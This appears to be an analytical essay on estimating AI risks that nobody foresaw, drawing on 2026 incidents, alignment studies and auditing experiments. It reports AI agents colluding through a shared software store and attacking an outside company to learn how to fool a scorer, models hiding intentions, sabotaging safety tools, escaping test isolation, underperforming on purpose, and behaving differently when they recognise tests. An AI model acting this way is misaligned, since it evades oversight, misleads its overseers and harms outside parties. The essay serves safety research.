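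In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

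The isolation failed because the agents all fetched software from the same internal store, which gave them a channel to one another, rather like the shared drain at Pirbright. A fault tree for a single agent could easily have covered only that agent's own environment and missed the channel.

The third surprise came from an experiment in February 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful. The team called the effect emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising they found a list of possible results, and those researchers rated the real ones highly surprising.

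By the end of the year, this kind of failure was known. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on real coding tasks later hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

### Were they on the list?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is useful to compare with these events because it dates from 2016. It lists five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), tasks too expensive for people to check closely, unsafe exploration, and bad behaviour in situations unlike the training data.

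The break-in is a clear case of reward hacking, and the website incidents are mostly side effects of a model pursuing its task. Emergent misalignment fits only loosely under the last problem, which was mainly about mistakes in unfamiliar situations rather than malicious answers.

Later lists come closer to the details. In February 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues named collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published three months before the break-in, assesses specific pathways for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. It describes the general threat as a model that works within an organisation and exploits or tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions. That description fits the agents' tampering with OpenAI's own systems, but it doesn't obviously cover their attack on Hugging Face, a separate organisation.

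| Description of the July 2026 break-in | Was it on an earlier list? |
|---|---|
| An AI system causes harm that its developers did not intend | Yes, on nearly any list |
| An AI system cheats to get a higher score | Yes, in 2016 |
| AI agents collude | Yes, in February 2025 |
| Isolated agents find a shared channel and attack an outside company to learn how a scorer works | Probably not |

All four descriptions are accurate, but the surprise rate for this event is 0% under the first three and 100% under the last. Under the broad categories of 2016, one of the three sets of events is arguably new, but a sample of three is compatible with almost any true rate. People also remember these events partly because they were surprising, so the events are not a fair sample of what goes wrong.

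The number of opportunities for a surprise is also unclear. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which a model had reached the open internet during testing, or about one per 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had left the internet connected by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records from cybersecurity testing. Four incidents among that many records would be about one in 35,000.

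### Which level matters?

A risk estimate can cover events nobody imagined if the analyst assigns a probability to a broad category rather than to specific scenarios. Suppose an analyst in 2025 had counted how often AI agents cheated in ways that affected outsiders, and used that rate for the following year. The estimate would have included the break-in, even though nobody had imagined the details. If the analyst had instead listed specific ways of cheating and added up their probabilities, the estimate would have left the break-in out.

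An estimate for the broad category could still have been much too low. In September 2026, Anthropic traced its own incidents to two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. The company had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models, so the risks were known but underappreciated.

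A narrower definition of "new" is more useful for preventing failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers could count a failure as new if their fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. The break-in would count as new under this definition, because OpenAI had already tried to isolate its agents. Some of the October incidents would also count, because Claude got around existing limits. More failures count as new under this definition than under the broad categories, but each one reveals a gap in the defences.

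### When can a developer stop testing?

Li and colleagues estimate the chance that a model's next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. Good–Turing methods can estimate this chance too, but a developer who checks the estimate after every session and stops testing as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues' method gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

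The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. In a simple version of the game, every session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and every session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the gambler breaks even on average:

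0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

If the true chance is above 10%, the gambler loses money on average. As long as the chance stays at 10% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance has fallen below 10%. Reaching $20 takes 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, and each new kind adds about 13 sessions. The full method combines bets of many sizes that start at different times.

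Li and colleagues tried this technique on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. About 15% of the sessions contained a failure, and they used an AI model to help sort the failures into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, though this result depends heavily on how the failures are sorted.

| How testers sort the failures | Chance that the next session contains a new kind |
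|---|---|
| All failures are one kind | 0% after the first failure |
| 538 kinds | Starts at about 15% and drops below 10% within about 3,000 sessions |
| Every failure is unique | Stays at about 15% however long testing continues |

The limit also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose a developer shows that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 0.1% per session. If the model handles ten million sessions a day, the limit allows up to 10,000 such failures a day. They might all be harmless, or one might be a disaster. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put a limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do unlimited harm.

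Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a related approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how common the known kinds would be after release.

The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations across four releases. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers later found that their method would have caught this before release. With only four releases to go on, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81% of releases. The study also left out business customers and most work by coding agents, where incidents like the more serious ones of 2026 might be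 more likely.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of known misbehaviour were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed substantially. The overall result is mild evidence against the idea that each generation brings mostly new problems, at least in ordinary conversation.

Rare disasters would still be hard to find this way. As Williams and colleagues note, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

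### Behaviours too rare to see

Researchers can estimate the probability of much rarer behaviours if somebody names the behaviour first. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change a copy of a model so that it produces the behaviour more often, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered copy misbehaves in 10% of its runs, and the original is a million times less likely to produce those runs. The original's probability of misbehaving is then about one in ten million.

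They tested this on two small language models with more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could work out separately, some as rare as one in a billion. For one of the models and events rarer than one in ten million, about 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 16 of the truth, using only 128 samples each. Ordinary sampling would need more than ten million runs to expect to see such an event once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies a similar method to harmful answers and can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

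In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare behaviour in steps, without access to the model's inner workings. Their main example is a model that writes far too much. They try many prompts, keep those that produce the longest answers, and vary them to find prompts that produce even longer ones. If each step keeps the top 10%, and after three steps 20% of the prompts produce answers above the length considered dangerous, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The results varied a lot with the starting set of prompts, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way of comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour happens in normal use.

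An earlier method, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), forecasts how risk grows with use. Jones, Tong and colleagues measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then extend the trend among the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts assume that people will use the model much as the testers did.

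All of these methods need a test that detects the behaviour, or at least a score for how close an answer comes to it. They are good for correcting estimates of underappreciated risks. Before July 2026, a developer could have used methods like these to estimate how often an agent would try to fool a scorer, but not to discover that agents might organise an attack through a shared software store.

### Do models behave differently in tests?

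Every estimate from testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way outside the test. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. When they asked it directly, it classified at least 98.9% of the sessions from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. For simulations based on real conversations, the rate was much closer to the rate for real use.

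Recognising a test can change what a model does. In simulated scenarios involving blackmail and other harmful acts, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test and more when it wrote that the situation was real. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, left out the full results of a similar set of tests because the model had often recognised them. If a model misbehaves only a tenth as often when it recognises a test, an estimate based on that test will be ten times too low.

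The error can also go the other way. In the incidents Anthropic reported in 2026, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it attacked real systems. A model that treats the real world as a test may take risks it would otherwise avoid. A single multiplier can't correct for this error, because the direction depends on whether the model treats the situation as a test or as real.

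Technical differences between tests and normal use also matter. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for GPT-5.4's misuse of the browser as a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real software.

### Can auditors find planted flaws?

Researchers can test how well auditors find flaws by planting some in a model. In the largest such experiment described here, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have a hidden flaw and deny it when asked. They used 14 flaws, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests, and planted each one in four models using different training methods. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its flaw, and the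 audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Audits | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all models | 35.5% |
| Best extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest training method | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest training method | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target model to continue. The right tool could make a particular flaw much easier to find. In one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone and in 15 of 16 with this tool.

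Earlier experiments used fewer models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit errors in how it was graded, then gave it to four teams of people. Three teams worked out what was wrong. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents, which succeeded in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. In an experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

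These rates would help estimate how many genuine flaws remain only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as genuine ones. Suppose an audit finds ten genuine flaws. At the 51.3% success rate, there would be about 20 in total, leaving ten to find. At 22.2%, there would be about 45, leaving 35. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best represents future models.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones in some ways. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model and can leave recognisable traces, whereas a natural flaw might be more spread out. The agent also knew there was a flaw to find, and it wasn't penalised for its nine wrong guesses. A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has no serious flaws or a dozen. However, the researchers also trained their models to hide the planted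 flaws, which might make them harder to find than natural ones.

A shared source can mislead several auditors at once. When the agent could read summaries of an earlier automated audit, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It identified models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but its successes with models that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. In half of the audits where it read the summaries, the agent used its questions to test ideas from them. Two auditors who read the same summaries would therefore tend to find the same flaws, which would distort a capture–recapture estimate.

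### Can language models write the list?

Engineers have also used language models for ordinary hazard analysis. In 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues had ChatGPT apply STPA, which looks for unsafe commands, to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable on its own, but a carefully designed division of work between it and human analysts could produce better results than human experts. That year, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system, and concluded that it might be a useful assistant. Current models are far more capable and would presumably do better.

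HAZOP requires applying every guide word to every component, which is tedious for people but well suited to an AI model. The model could also examine the same system in several ways and combine the results. But if every team uses similar models, their lists may have the same gaps, just as the AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested often failed together.

Language models make it easier to test a hazard search on plans from before a real accident, because a model whose training data ends before the accident can't draw on reports of it. For instance, OpenAI could give an older model the plans of the test environment that its agents escaped from in July 2026, and see whether the model lists the shared software store as a hazard. Repeating this with many incidents would show how often such a search finds the pathway that led to the accident, although most of the incidents would be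 small.

### What could supply a total?

Estimating an "other" branch by subtraction requires a figure for the total risk. For rockets, that figure comes from the launch record, but AI has no comparable record. A long period without a catastrophe from older models is weak evidence about the risk from a much more capable one.

Forecasts are a possible substitute, but they are hard to combine. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave about a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Carlsmith's original estimate for a single pathway was 5% by 2070. If we treated the first number as the total risk and the second as the risk from known pathways, the risk from unlisted pathways would be negative. The two estimates define the disaster differently, but the larger problem is that they come from people who disagree about the risk.

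Small incidents could be used to estimate the total risk if anyone knew how often they grow into large ones. Suppose there are ten incidents a year as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The risk would be about 1% a year, whatever pathways the incidents followed. Developers can count the incidents, but the 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and the real probability would probably change with each generation of models.

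The remaining option is to borrow a margin from other technologies. AI companies compete to release a fast-changing technology, so someone who applied NASA's table literally might choose its margin ratio of 4, for new technology developed in a hurry, or 9, for the most extreme cases. Both ratios are for projects where safety doesn't come first, and the companies would probably dispute that this describes them.

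These ratios multiply the calculated risk by 5 or 10, which works for small probabilities but not for some published estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith's later estimate was more than 10%, and ten times that would be more than 100%. The last two columns below stay under 100% because they show the probability that at least one of 5 or 10 independent risks of the original size occurs.

| Calculated risk | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 10 | 5 independent risks | 10 independent risks |
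|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 50% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 41% | 65% |

None of these figures is a sound estimate of the total risk from AI. The table applies only to full assessments, and Carlsmith's assessment covers a single pathway. The table is also based on machines that engineers could repair and use again after a failure, and it does not account for a system that searches for gaps in its own safeguards.

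Companies' own assessments are even harder to adjust with a multiplier, because they may describe risk without giving a number. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) calls the risk it assessed "very low, but not fully negligible". Multiplying that risk by ten gives 1 in 10,000 if "very low" means 1 in 100,000, but 1 in 10 if it means 1 in 100. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that parts of it covered only risks from failures like those already found in Claude Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.
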